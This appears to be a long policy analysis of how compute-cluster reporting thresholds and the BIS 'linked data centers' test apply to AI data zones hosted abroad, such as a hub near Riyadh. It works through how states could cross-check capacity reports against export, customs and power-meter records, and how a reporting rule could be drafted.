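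The draft's condition that such a hub be physically isolated complicates this. If the condition forbids a network cable between the hub and the rest of the building, the two parts could not lawfully become one cluster. If it concerns only walls, doors and access, they could. The final regulations or the operator's agreement would need to specify which meaning applies.

#### Owners

Suppose instead that a Saudi subsidiary owned the chips in the hub and its American parent owned those in Virginia. Even with a fast connection between the sites, the parent would own only 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and the 2024 proposal does not cover the subsidiary or add its chips to the parent's. BIS could require the parent to report the whole cluster only if it knew that the parent's engineers ran both sites as one system.

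Lenders often want each data centre held by a separate company, so that trouble at one site does not put the loans on another at risk. The draft Hub Law would have the same effect, because it requires the provider of a Virtual Hub to be a Saudi company. A supervisor could therefore expect many groups to hold their chips through several subsidiaries.

Dividing the chips among owners does not reduce the compute used in a run. If the parent trains a model on both sites, it conducts a single run above 10²⁶ operations and must report it. If two unrelated companies each train a copy at their own site and average the copies, both are presumably conducting the same run. The proposal's threshold applies to the whole run, not each participant's share, so any participant that is a covered U.S. person should report the total.

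#### Successive runs

A company can also use the sites one after the other. Suppose it trains the model in the hub for 33 days, using 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then copies the weights to Virginia and trains there for another 33 days. An ordinary 10 Gbit/s connection could move the weights in about eleven minutes. A cluster threshold does not account for training split this way.

In Europe and California the developer would count both stages, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶. Under the 2024 proposal it could claim to have conducted two runs, just as it could after a pause at a single site. Moving between countries gives the developer no extra argument, because the proposal's definition of a training run does not mention place. The move does make the claim look more natural, since the two stages would have separate bills and staff.

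### The "linked data centers" test of November 2026

BIS treats sites differently in its rule on remote access to chips. The rule requires a licence when one data centre or several "linked data centers" give companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP.

Under BIS's interim final rule, data centres are linked when "networking infrastructure" connects their "physical and virtual facilities" in order to "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole", as quoted in the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (Legal 500, 2026). The definition is in § 744.24(d)(2) of the export regulations, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). It covers "digitally-linked infrastructure, not just physically-linked infrastructure",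 as quoted in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

The test depends on what the sites do together and sets no minimum network speed, so two data centres joined by a slow line can count as linked if their operator runs them as one system. Holland & Knight describes such sites as ones that "operate as a single pooled resource".

The quoted definition joins its three activities with "and", which suggests that linked sites must do all of them. Katten's paraphrase uses "or", so a nightly backup between two sites would be enough to meet it. The quoted wording is the more reliable guide, though a cautious operator would prepare for both readings.

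#### What the rule adds together

The rule counts the computing power that restricted companies can use, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the total the same way. Suppose a Chinese company rents three Nvidia GB300 racks at a site in Europe. National Law Review puts the three racks at 11.7 million TPP, just below the limit. If the company rents three more at a linked site, its access rises to 23.3 million TPP and the operator needs a licence.

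When the racks belong to different restricted customers, the rule does not make clear whether the operator must add up their access, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The limit covers access "to or for companies", in the plural, which supports combining their access. Katten recommend that operators track the total for each customer group, which would fit a limit that applies to each group separately.

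The National Law Review points out that the rule restricts exports, so it does not by its terms cover computing power rented from a facility in the United States. If the Chinese company rented three racks near Riyadh and three in Virginia, the Virginia racks would need no licence, but they might still count toward the Saudi site's total if a link made the two a unified whole.

#### Looking through to the parent

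Splitting access among subsidiaries is no easier. The Bureau of Industry and Security applies the rule to companies "headquartered in, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in" Macau or an arms-embargoed country. So a Singaporean company with a Chinese parent is a restricted customer wherever it rents chips.

Exporters must also find out whether anyone in those countries directly or indirectly owns or controls the data centre's customers. According to National Law Review, BIS wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Holland & Knight reads this as widening the idea of an ultimate parent to include control as well as ownership. That would cover a company that has sold most of its shares in a subsidiary but still appoints the managers.

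#### The two sites under this test

The November rule does not apply to the Californian company, which has no restricted customers. The rule's limit would also be too low for reporting large clusters, since each of the company's sites has 960 million TPP, 80 times the limit. A drafter can still borrow the rule's method for deciding which sites' capacity to add together. The table compares that method with the earlier American texts, and each row describes a different connection between the site near Riyadh and the one in Virginia.

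| Connection and use | 2023 order | 2024 proposal, read literally | November 2026 test, by analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public internet only; separate work | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| 400 Gbit/s line used only for backups | Separate | One cluster | Probably separate |
| 100 Gbit/s line; customers' queries and data shared between the sites | Separate | Separate | Linked |
| 100 Gbit/s line; one model trained with few exchanges | Separate | Separate | Probably linked |
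| 32,000 Gbit/s line; one model trained in the ordinary way | Separate | One cluster | Linked |

The row on training with few exchanges shows why a drafter might prefer the November test. The sites share one job, divide the data between them and keep matching copies of the model, which fits all three activities in the definition. The wording supports only a "probably" because BIS appears to have written the definition with cloud services in mind, and "balance workloads" usually means sending each task to whichever machine is free.

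The test works poorly when sites share customers' queries. Large cloud companies routinely balance work and copy data among their data centres, so a cluster threshold that used this test would add together most of their machines worldwide. That does less harm in the export rule, because BIS counts only what restricted customers can use. In a general reporting rule, it would produce one very large number that combines training sites with ordinary web hosting.

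An operator can also start or stop sharing work between sites quickly by changing its software, although leasing or lighting a new fibre may take months. Officials who relied on a single annual filing could therefore miss sites that shared work for only one training run.

If a Saudi subsidiary owned the chips in the hub, an official could still add both sets of chips by attributing them to their ultimate parent in California, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The November rule looks through to the parents of customers who use the chips, so a drafter would have to extend this approach to the companies that own them. It would work badly for a joint venture with two equal shareholders, which may have no ultimate parent.

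Adding sites together can take a company outside a rule that uses a percentage threshold. For example, BIS applies the older export control to restricted companies that use more than half of a data centre's computing power. A customer with 15,000 of the 24,000 chips near Riyadh uses 62.5 per cent of that site, but only about 31 per cent of the two sites combined. A drafter who uses a percentage should calculate it for each site, even if the rule measures capacity across linked sites.

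#### How settled the test is

The November rule is in force, but its legal basis is open to challenge. For years BIS told companies that providing computing power was not subject to the export regulations. It said so in a 2009 advisory opinion, which Legal 500's alert says it reaffirmed in 2014. According to WilmerHale, BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority over remote access that has not become law. A court could take that as a sign that BIS lacked the power.

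The wording may also change. Morrison Foerster identifies the method of adding sites together as a key issue for companies to raise in their comments. The doubts about BIS's power concern its authority to license a service abroad, so they would not apply to a statute in which Congress, or another legislature, directly required owners to report linked sites.

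## How to check reports when two states each hold part of the evidence

An official who receives a capacity report on a cluster in a data zone can rarely check it alone. The guest state is more likely to have the company's filings. The host state controls the ports and the grid, so it can learn what equipment arrived and how much electricity the site uses. Officials can combine the two sets of records to judge whether a reported figure is plausible, though neither set gives the cluster's capacity directly.

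Suppose the United States and Saudi Arabia have agreed on a hub near Riyadh governed by American law, and the Saudi branch of a Californian company runs it. The hub agreement requires the company to report its capacity to the United States, whatever the size.

| Record | Holder | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capacity report** | United States | The speed the company claims | Any machines the company omitted |
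| **Export licences and shipping records** | United States | Number and model of chips, and the buyer | Moves and resales after delivery |
| **Developer's filings** | California or the EU | That a large model exists, sometimes its training compute | Where the chips are |
| **Customs entries** | Saudi Arabia | Chips entering the Kingdom, and the importer | Which hall the chips went to |
| **Grid connection** | Saudi Arabia | The most power the site may draw | How much of it the site uses |
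| **Metered power** | Saudi Arabia | The actual load | The type of chip and its work |
| **Building plans** | Saudi Arabia | Floor space, cooling and construction stages | Whether the machines have arrived |

The United States has the export records in this example because American export law covers the chips, not because it is the guest. If India were the guest, the United States would still have those records, and India might have little evidence beyond what the company had told it.

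Records of chips are more useful than records of buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips because a developer could combine several distant clusters of about 5,000 chips, each needing only about 6 megawatts. That much power does not stand out, since *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s need. Power use is therefore better for checking declared sites than for finding undeclared ones.

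### Reconciling the two sets

The two states can compare their records in five steps:

1. **Match the site and the date.** A hub may be one hall in a building with a single electricity meter, so officials need to know which rooms the meter serves. They should also compare records from the same month.
2. **Replace FLOP/s with chips.** The company should give the number and model of its chips, the number format behind its capacity figure, and any machines it left out because their network was too slow.
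3. **Follow the chips.** Officials compare the exporters' shipments with the customs entries and the company's inventory, using serial numbers where both sides have them.
4. **Convert the chips into power.** The result is a range, which they compare with the site's highest metered demand.
5. **Ask about the remaining gap.** The company may have a simple explanation. If it can't support one with documents, the states can ask to count the machines.

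Checking in this order rules out harmless explanations before anyone accuses the company of hiding a cluster. Each kind of mismatch suggests different causes, usually more than one.

| Mismatch | Most likely cause | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| More chips in customs records than in the report, with high power use | A missing report, possibly from another owner in the building | A list of everyone who owns chips behind the meter |
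| The same chips in both sets, but different FLOP/s | A different definition | The number format and the network condition |
| More chips in customs records than in the report, with low power use | Chips in storage | A count of the storeroom, repeated a few months later |
| More chips in the report than in customs records, with low power use | Delayed construction, if the report includes planned machines | Building inspections and delivery dates |
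| More chips in export records than in customs records | Chips in transit or diverted to another country | Shipping documents and serial numbers |

Delays can make a company's honest forecast wrong. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, is running more than a year late. If a company had reported that it expected to install machines there within six months, officials who went to check would have found an unfinished building.

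Low power use is harder to interpret. The chips may be in boxes, or installed and waiting for work. Epoch AI says average consumption at AI data centres is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. A month at 70 per cent is therefore normal, but a month at 10 per cent needs an explanation.

### A site reported at 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s that draws 150 megawatts

Suppose the company reports a capacity of 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, and the Saudi grid operator's meter reads 150 megawatts. Converting that reading into chips requires several assumptions:

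- The reading is the site's highest demand during the month, and the meter serves only the hub.
- Cooling and other building systems add 20 to 40 per cent to the power of the computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses 20 per cent for the largest cloud companies and 40 per cent for other operators.
- Each H100 accounts for 1.45 kilowatts of computing equipment. Nvidia rates an eight-chip server at 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 per chip, and Epoch AI adds 14 per cent for equipment outside the AI servers.
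- Each Blackwell chip accounts for 2.02 kilowatts. Epoch AI puts the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 megawatts of computing equipment and the equivalent of 1,019,000 H100s. The calculation treats every chip there as a Blackwell worth 2.5 H100s.
- All the chips are running at their rated power when the meter records the peak, and all of them count toward the cluster.

Dividing 150 megawatts by 1.4 and by 1.2 leaves 107 to 125 megawatts for the computing equipment.

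| | H100 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips that the power could supply** | 74,000 to 86,000 | 53,000 to 62,000 |
| **Capacity of those chips at 16 bits** | 7.4 to 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 1.3 to 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
| **Chips needed for the reported capacity** | 80,000 | 32,000 |
| **Site power those chips would need** | 140 to 163 MW | 78 to 91 MW |
| **Does the report fit the meter reading?** | Yes | No |

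If the hall contains H100s, the United States can provisionally accept the report. If it contains Blackwell chips, 59 to 72 megawatts are unexplained, enough to power another 21,000 to 30,000 chips. The hall's true computing capacity would then be above the old American threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, although the reported capacity is below it. Blackwell is more likely, because the United States counted its 2025 approvals for the Gulf in GB300s, which are Blackwell chips. The report should therefore stay open until the company or the export records show which chips the hall contains.

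If the chips are Blackwells, the meter reading contradicts the report even at 3.3 kilowatts of site power per chip, the highest ratio in Humain's plans. At that ratio the reading implies about 45,000 chips and 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, still more than the company reported. The hot climate near Riyadh would also favour the lower chip numbers in the table, because cooling would use more power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* estimates that a planned site in Texas with hot summers and closed-loop cooling would need about 2 gigawatts of site power for 1.4 gigawatts of computing equipment, or about 43 per cent more.

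The H100 result is less certain, because chips do not always draw their full rated power. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which an eight-chip H100 server peaked at 8.4 kilowatts, 18 per cent below its rating. At that draw, 150 megawatts would supply about 90,000 to 104,000 H100s, and the reported figure would be 11 to 23 per cent too low. Storage servers on the same meter could explain that gap, so it justifies a question about the inventory but not an accusation.

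The result would change much more if 150 megawatts were the monthly average rather than the peak. If the average were 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, the site's capacity would be 188 to 250 megawatts, enough for 92,000 to 143,000 H100s, and the report would be too low for either generation of chip. Officials should therefore ask the grid operator for the site's peak power draw as well as its total monthly energy use.

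### How well outsiders can estimate capacity

Outsiders can make a rougher version of this calculation without either state's files. Epoch AI looks for cooling units, backup generators and substations in satellite images. It estimates each cooling unit's capacity from details such as its type and number of fans, using a model built on the specifications of hundreds of products. It uses the total to estimate how much power the computing equipment can draw, and infers the likely chips from what the owner was buying at the time. It checks its estimates against permits and company statements.

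Counting cooling towers and their fans can give a very accurate estimate of a data centre's cooling capacity. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven towers with two fans each and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow given in a permit converts to about 212 megawatts.

Epoch AI's stated margins are wider than that case suggests. The specifications imply that true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure. The two estimates that Epoch AI could compare with a known cooling capacity were nearly exact. Where it had only another reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, its figures were between 77 and 118 per cent of that value. However, it had tuned the model on reference data, so errors at new sites could be larger. Its broader analysis suggests that an estimate of computing power in megawatts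 falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time.

Suppose Epoch AI estimated that the site near Riyadh had 115 megawatts of computing equipment, with an 80 per cent range of about 82 to 161 megawatts. If the chips were Blackwells, that range would imply 1.0 to 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, and an outsider would have reason to doubt the report even without a meter reading. If they were H100s, it would imply 5.6 × 10¹⁹ to 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which would be consistent with the report.

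The type of chip can matter more than the error in the power estimate. Epoch AI expects the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, the OpenAI site in Abu Dhabi, to provide the equivalent of 253,000 H100s. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a 170-megawatt site in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of only 81,000, because Huawei's chips are less efficient. Stargate UAE would therefore provide more than two and a half times as much computing power per megawatt.

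Recognising the equipment in satellite images is also difficult. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which it rejected as unrealistic for the building. Standard Amazon data centres can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, so an official would find its readings harder to reproduce.

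Outside evidence is weaker in the Gulf than in the United States, where local governments often publish permits. When Epoch AI updated its page on Stargate UAE on 18 November 2026, its latest high-resolution image was a year old. Epoch AI expected the first two buildings to start operating in December 2026, partly by comparing them with the delayed building in Ajman. The trade directory Data Center Map has restricted public access to addresses in some countries because of the situation in the Middle East. A host state with building inspectors should know much better than either source whether construction is late.

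Outsiders also miss many sites altogether. Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Epoch says sites below 100 megawatts are easier to miss, and the hall of 20,000 chips near Riyadh would be well below that. When a hub is inside a larger building, a satellite image can show the shared cooling plant but not which hall it serves.

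Epoch AI also uses different definitions from a reporting rule. It groups buildings that are usually less than 10 kilometres apart and have a common operator or hardware owner, whether or not a network joins them. It measures speed at 8 bits, so its figure for a site of H100s or Blackwells will be about twice the figure in an accurate 16-bit report.

### Training or serving, and for whom

An accurate chip count and power reading don't show whether the machines are training a model or answering customers' questions. At 35 per cent utilisation, a site with 80,000 H100s could use about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for training in 90 days, or none, and its monthly electricity bills might look much the same.

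The level of a cluster's power load is a weak clue to whether it is training or serving models. Vercellino and colleagues cite measurements in which training clusters peaked within about 3 per cent of the power available to them, while clusters serving models left about 21 per cent unused. To interpret this difference, a host would need to know how much spare power the operator had planned.

Faster meters might do better. When thousands of chips train one model together, they alternate about once a second between heavy computation and exchanging results, and the site's power use rises and falls in step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks this rhythm as it drifts. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96 per cent of ordinary training runs, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

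Kimpson and colleagues tested the method only on simulated power data. Other loads with a similar cycle could also trigger it. Even if it works as well at a real site, it would show only that training was probably under way. The host would still need the number of chips and their utilisation to estimate the FLOP.

The host state would not learn whose run it was either. Epoch AI's *Overview* of chip ownership notes that most leading developers do not own the chips they use, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) adds that a system's location does not determine who uses it, since many can be used remotely. The landlord may not know who the user is either. The rental contract and the developer's filing are the best evidence of who is training a model, and the host state may have neither.

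### Obstacles to sharing

Confidentiality laws may prevent the two states from exchanging records even if both want to. A capacity report can reveal how fast a company is expanding, and an export file may include customers and prices. The American Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. The Defense Production Act, under which BIS surveyed developers in 2024, has its own confidentiality rule. American officials would therefore need lawyers to confirm that they may share a company's answers with Saudi Arabia, even in confidence. Getting the company's written consent would often be the quickest solution.

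Article 78 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the two sides have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Without one, the Commission probably would not share a notice about a model trained near Riyadh with Saudi regulators.

Electricity data may be easier to share. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with notes on how to verify it, describes such data as generally less sensitive than other intelligence sources. Companies may disagree. Vercellino and colleagues report that large cloud providers rarely disclose their sites' loads and regard them as business-sensitive. A load figure that reveals little about a state's intelligence methods may still help a competitor.

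A guest's immunity could also limit metering. Saudi Arabia can read a meter outside a hub without entering it, and a monthly total is hard to describe as the guest's protected data. A meter that takes two readings a second is more contentious, because it could show when a government was training a model. The guest of a Private Hub could argue that its immunity for data and technology covers these readings. Summaries of the draft Hub Law do not settle this, so a host that wants fast readings should get the guest's agreement before installing the meter.

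Sometimes the states can check a report without exchanging files. In the 150-megawatt example, American officials could calculate from export records that 32,000 Blackwell chips should need no more than about 91 megawatts. They could then ask Saudi Arabia only whether the site's peak demand had exceeded 100 megawatts. Saudi Arabia would answer yes, and the United States would know to question the company. Saudi Arabia would learn little about the report, and the grid operator would not have to release its readings.

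Few existing channels suit this purpose. If the two states have a customs mutual assistance agreement, their customs services can exchange records, but usually only to enforce customs law. BIS also checks how foreign buyers use American goods, including through visits after delivery, and could count chips at a hub if the host and the operator let its officers in. These checks focus on compliance with the export licence, so an accurate chip count would not by itself show that a company had filed every report.

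The reporting conditions on American chip approvals for the Gulf are closer to what the two states need. But the companies send those reports to Washington, and the published descriptions mention no duty to share them with the host state. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends a wider American framework for AI infrastructure abroad. The two governments could agree to exchange records as part of such a framework or in an agreement covering a single hub.

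The United States may eventually need less help from the host. According to Mondaq, the Chip Security Act would direct BIS to require location tracking for exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in 2026, and a companion version went into the Senate's annual defence bill. Tracking could show whether 32,000 or 60,000 chips were near Riyadh, but it would cover only chips under American control and would not show who was using them. Other guest states would still have to ask Washington for the tracking data, as they would for export records.

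## How to draft a reporting rule that covers zones

A reporting rule for data zones must specify who files, whether the companies in a group count as one, how widely to add up their capacity and which state gets the report. Lawmakers have already answered similar questions for cash, chemicals and electricity. The examples below keep the old American cluster threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP/s but fix the precision at 16 bits, so that 40,000 Blackwell chips reach it. They cover only clusters, because European and Californian law already imposes duties on developers for training runs.

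### Who reports

| Who reports | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| **Chip owner** | Knows the number and model of its chips | May be a company with no staff, set up to hold a loan |
| **Site operator** | Has a building the host state can always find | Often can't see what customers install |
| **Chip exporter** | Already keeps shipping records | Loses track of chips after delivery |
| **Developer** | Knows how much computation a run used | Has nothing to report on idle machines |

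US cash reporting rules put the duty to report on an intermediary. When a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, the bank, not the customer, must file a report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. This works because the bank counts the money and because there are far fewer banks than customers.

Neither reason applies to data centres. A landlord sees deliveries and a power bill, but the tenant may keep the hall locked. Few companies hold 10²⁰ FLOP/s of computing capacity, while thousands of buildings could house part of it. It is therefore better to require reports from the chip owner and from any tenant with exclusive use of the machines for a month or more. Including those tenants would settle whether a long-term tenant "comes into possession" of a cluster, which BIS left unclear in 2024.

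An owner can fail to file, so the site operator should have a small duty to check. It could ask each customer drawing more than 10 megawatts (roughly 4,000 Blackwell chips with their cooling) for proof that the customer has filed or doesn't have to, and give officials the names of those that refuse.

The usual objection is the cost to small operators. BIS certified in 2024 that its proposal would have no significant effect on small businesses, since every company near the thresholds was a "well-resourced" technology company, according to the Federal Register. That argument is convincing for chip owners but less so for landlords, because a firm with a dozen employees can have one very large tenant. Such a firm could afford to send that tenant a letter each quarter, but not to count the tenant's chips, and it would probably get the count wrong.

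### Whether affiliates count

Counting affiliates would close the gap that BIS's 2024 definition left for foreign subsidiaries, but the drafter needs a test for which companies count as affiliates.

FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) tells banks to presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even if one person owns them all. A bank can depart from this presumption if the facts suggest otherwise, such as when the businesses share staff and an address or one repeatedly pays another's bills. In one of FinCEN's examples, two such companies deposit $6,000 and $5,000 on the same day, and the bank must report the combined $11,000.

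Those facts have counterparts in computing. If the same engineers run the hall near Riyadh and a site in Virginia, and the parent company pays for both, it makes little sense to treat the owners as unrelated. But FinCEN's starting presumption suits banks, which learn about their customers' affairs only through ordinary business. A parent company knows what its subsidiaries own, so a compute rule should start by counting the whole group's compute.

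A drafter could adapt the stricter ownership test in BIS's Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which extended certain export restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed parties (Tewarie 2025, *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications*). BIS suspended the rule for a year that November during a trade truce with China, so its current status needs checking, but a drafter could use the test even if the rule is not in force.

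Setting the ownership line at half, instead of more than half, matters for joint ventures. If two equal partners own a company with 24,000 chips in a hub, each counts all 24,000. A partner with another 24,000 chips at home would pass the threshold, while one with no other chips would not. If the line were more than half, neither partner would count the venture's chips.

The Affiliates Rule also adds together the stakes of several listed owners. A reporting rule can't copy this, because BIS has a list of restricted parties and there is no equivalent list of compute owners. The rule would therefore not combine the stakes of three developers that each own a third of a data hall. A drafter should add a second test, the power to direct how the machines are used, to catch a company that has sold most of its shares in a subsidiary but still runs its chips.

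A subsidiary may not know what the rest of its group owns, and its parent may refuse to say. The Affiliates Rule is a good model here too. An exporter that can't determine who owns its customer must apply for a licence, so it gains nothing by not knowing. Under a compute rule modelled on it, a company that can't establish its group's total would have to report.

### How far to add capacity up

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 sets a reporting threshold for total production at each site. Its members declare chemical plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague. One category of declaration covers sites whose plants together make more than 200 tonnes a year of certain ordinary organic chemicals. The treaty defines a plant site as a local grouping of plants "under one operational control", so a company that made 150 tonnes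 at each of two distant sites would declare neither in this category.

That gap does little harm in chemistry, because a factory in one country can't easily finish a reaction begun in another. But two computing sites can train the same model at the same time, so a local definition leaves much more unreported. Under the phrase about operational control, two companies in one building also count as two sites, even though a short cable could connect their machines.

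Several bills in Congress base their thresholds on electricity instead. The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, H.R. 9183, would require operators of large AI data centres to report their environmental effects annually to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) paraphrases the bill as covering any facility or connected group above 50 megawatts. The companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026), covers facilities on a single site or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites".

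The bill doesn't define "otherwise connected". A court would more likely interpret the phrase using the two terms before it, which both describe neighbouring land, and count only sites that share something physical, such as a road or a substation, than accept a literal reading in which a fibre cable connects Riyadh to Virginia. The bill also doesn't require the sites to have the same owner, so two unrelated companies on adjoining plots might count as one data centre, and it doesn't settle which of them files. It doesn't mention sites abroad either, and American courts would probably confine it to the United States.

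H.R. 9183 was still in committee in November 2026. It lapses when this Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats will control.

Two other drafts draw the boundary differently. The U.S. House of Representatives' *No Harm Data Centers Act* (2026), a bill about electricity prices, counts facilities "behind a single point of interconnection" with the grid if their combined peak demand exceeds 50 megawatts. Officials can check this easily because the grid operator knows where each connection is. But a campus with two connections of 40 megawatts each would not be covered. A discussion draft from Sen. Markey's office groups facilities that have the same owner and lie in the same utility area. It would cover that campus, unless two subsidiaries each owned half and "owner" did not include their parent company.

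A worldwide count also has a precedent. BIS's AI Diffusion Rule would have let approved companies build data centres abroad if they kept at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Companies would have needed a global inventory to calculate that share. BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody knows how well they would have kept such an inventory.

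The table applies each method to two cases. In the first, a company has 24,000 chips in a Saudi hub and 24,000 in Virginia. In the second, it has all 48,000 in one Saudi building, half in a hub and half in an ordinary hall.

| Method | What it adds together | Riyadh and Virginia | Hub and hall in one building |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chemical Weapons Convention** | Plants at one site under one operational control | Separate | Together |
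| **H.R. 9183 and its companion** | Adjacent or "otherwise connected" sites | Probably separate | Together |
| **No Harm Data Centers Act** | Facilities behind one grid connection | Separate | Together if they share a connection |
| **Markey discussion draft** | One owner's facilities in one utility area | Separate | Together |
| **AI Diffusion Rule** | An operator's chips worldwide | Together | Together |

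The linked-site test in BIS's November 2026 rule would fall between these, since its result depends on what the two sites do together.

A worldwide total for each corporate group is simpler because nobody has to measure cables or define a network, and moving chips between countries doesn't change the total. But one global figure mixes training halls with small sites that only serve customers. A drafter can avoid that by using the total only to decide who must report, then requiring details of each large site. Some companies would have to report even though their sites never work together, but they would file only a few pages about machines they already list in their accounts.

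### Deliberate splitting

Cash reporting rules also address people who split transactions to stay under the threshold. *Aggregation*, a page of the online federal regulations (eCFR), requires a bank to add together transactions at all its domestic branches that it knows are by or on behalf of the same person on the same business day. If a customer deposits $6,000 at a New York branch and $6,000 at the same bank's London branch, the London deposit doesn't count. A compute rule that copied this wording would leave out the hub near Riyadh, the site the drafter most wants to cover.

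The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* backs up the counting rule by making it a crime to divide transactions among one or more banks "for the purpose of evading" a report, even if the money is legal. The penalty is up to five years in prison.

The state of mind that prosecutors must prove has caused trouble. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and bought cashier's cheques at several banks, each for less than $10,000. In 1994 the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew that splitting the purchases was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, and prosecutors now have to show only that the defendant meant to evade the report, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sample Instruction*.

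An offence like this would work less well for clusters. Few people have an ordinary reason to deposit $9,500 at each of five banks in one afternoon, but companies divide capacity among sites because of power, land and loans. A prosecutor would rarely find a document showing that a company did so to stay under the threshold, and the threat of prison might deter honest engineers from sensible designs. The law should rely mainly on the counting rule, which applies regardless of motive. The penalty for deliberate splitting could then be a fine and a duty to report the capacity as if it were undivided.

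### Which state receives the report

If a zone agreement names the guest state as the recipient, reports go to the state whose law governs the data hall, and a company that chose the zone for its law should find that acceptable. The host state must consent to this arrangement because it signs the agreement. If it objects to a foreign government collecting information about a site on its soil, it can refuse.

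When the agreement doesn't name a recipient for the reports, the host is the better default. Every zone has exactly one host, while a Virtual Hub can have as many foreign states as it has customers. The host can also enforce the reporting duty, since it controls land, power and imports. However, companies may choose a zone precisely to keep information from the host. Still, a default that guests dislike is useful because it gives them a reason to negotiate a named recipient.

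The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a "Host State" as one on whose territory another member's facilities lie. When inspectors visit such a facility, the state it belongs to has the duties of the inspected party, and a host that is also a member must help the inspectors get there. This could support putting the reporting duty on the guest state, but information under the convention goes to the OPCW, which neither state controls. Computing has no such body, so if India ran a cluster near Riyadh and also received the reports, it would be reporting to itself. A rule should send reports on a government's own cluster to the other state.

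#### Protecting what the reports contain

A list of large clusters with their addresses would be valuable to a thief, a saboteur or a competitor. BIS called the information it sought in 2024 "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. Under the Senate companion to H.R. 9183, the EPA would publish environmental reports, except for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Publication makes sense for water use and noise, which affect the neighbours, but officials should keep reports on chips confidential and publish only totals. If only two companies file in a zone, even a total lets each subtract its own figure and learn the other's.

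The recipient of a report can also ask for less information. A company can confirm that its group passes the worldwide threshold without telling Saudi Arabia how many chips it has in Virginia. The rule should state that a private confidentiality agreement does not excuse a failure to report. Public officials sign such agreements too. The No Harm Data Centers Act would stop courts from enforcing them against officials in disputes about data-centre construction, and a zone agreement could similarly protect officials who need to answer the other state's questions.

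### Keeping the threshold current

The $10,000 cash threshold has not changed in more than fifty years, although $10,000 in 1970 was worth over $80,000 in today's money. Banks filed about 21.5 million cash reports in 2025, according to a letter from the House Financial Services Committee (2026). The letter also cites a 2024 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4 per cent of such reports. ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) describes a bill that would raise the threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. Roland (2026) reports in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties to raise AML* that FinCEN's director told lawmakers in July 2026 that officials might act on the thresholds.

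A compute threshold that is never updated would become outdated in the same way, but much faster. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the computing power of leading AI clusters had been doubling about every nine months. At that rate, it would grow roughly a hundredfold in five years, so reviewing the threshold every five years would be far too slow.

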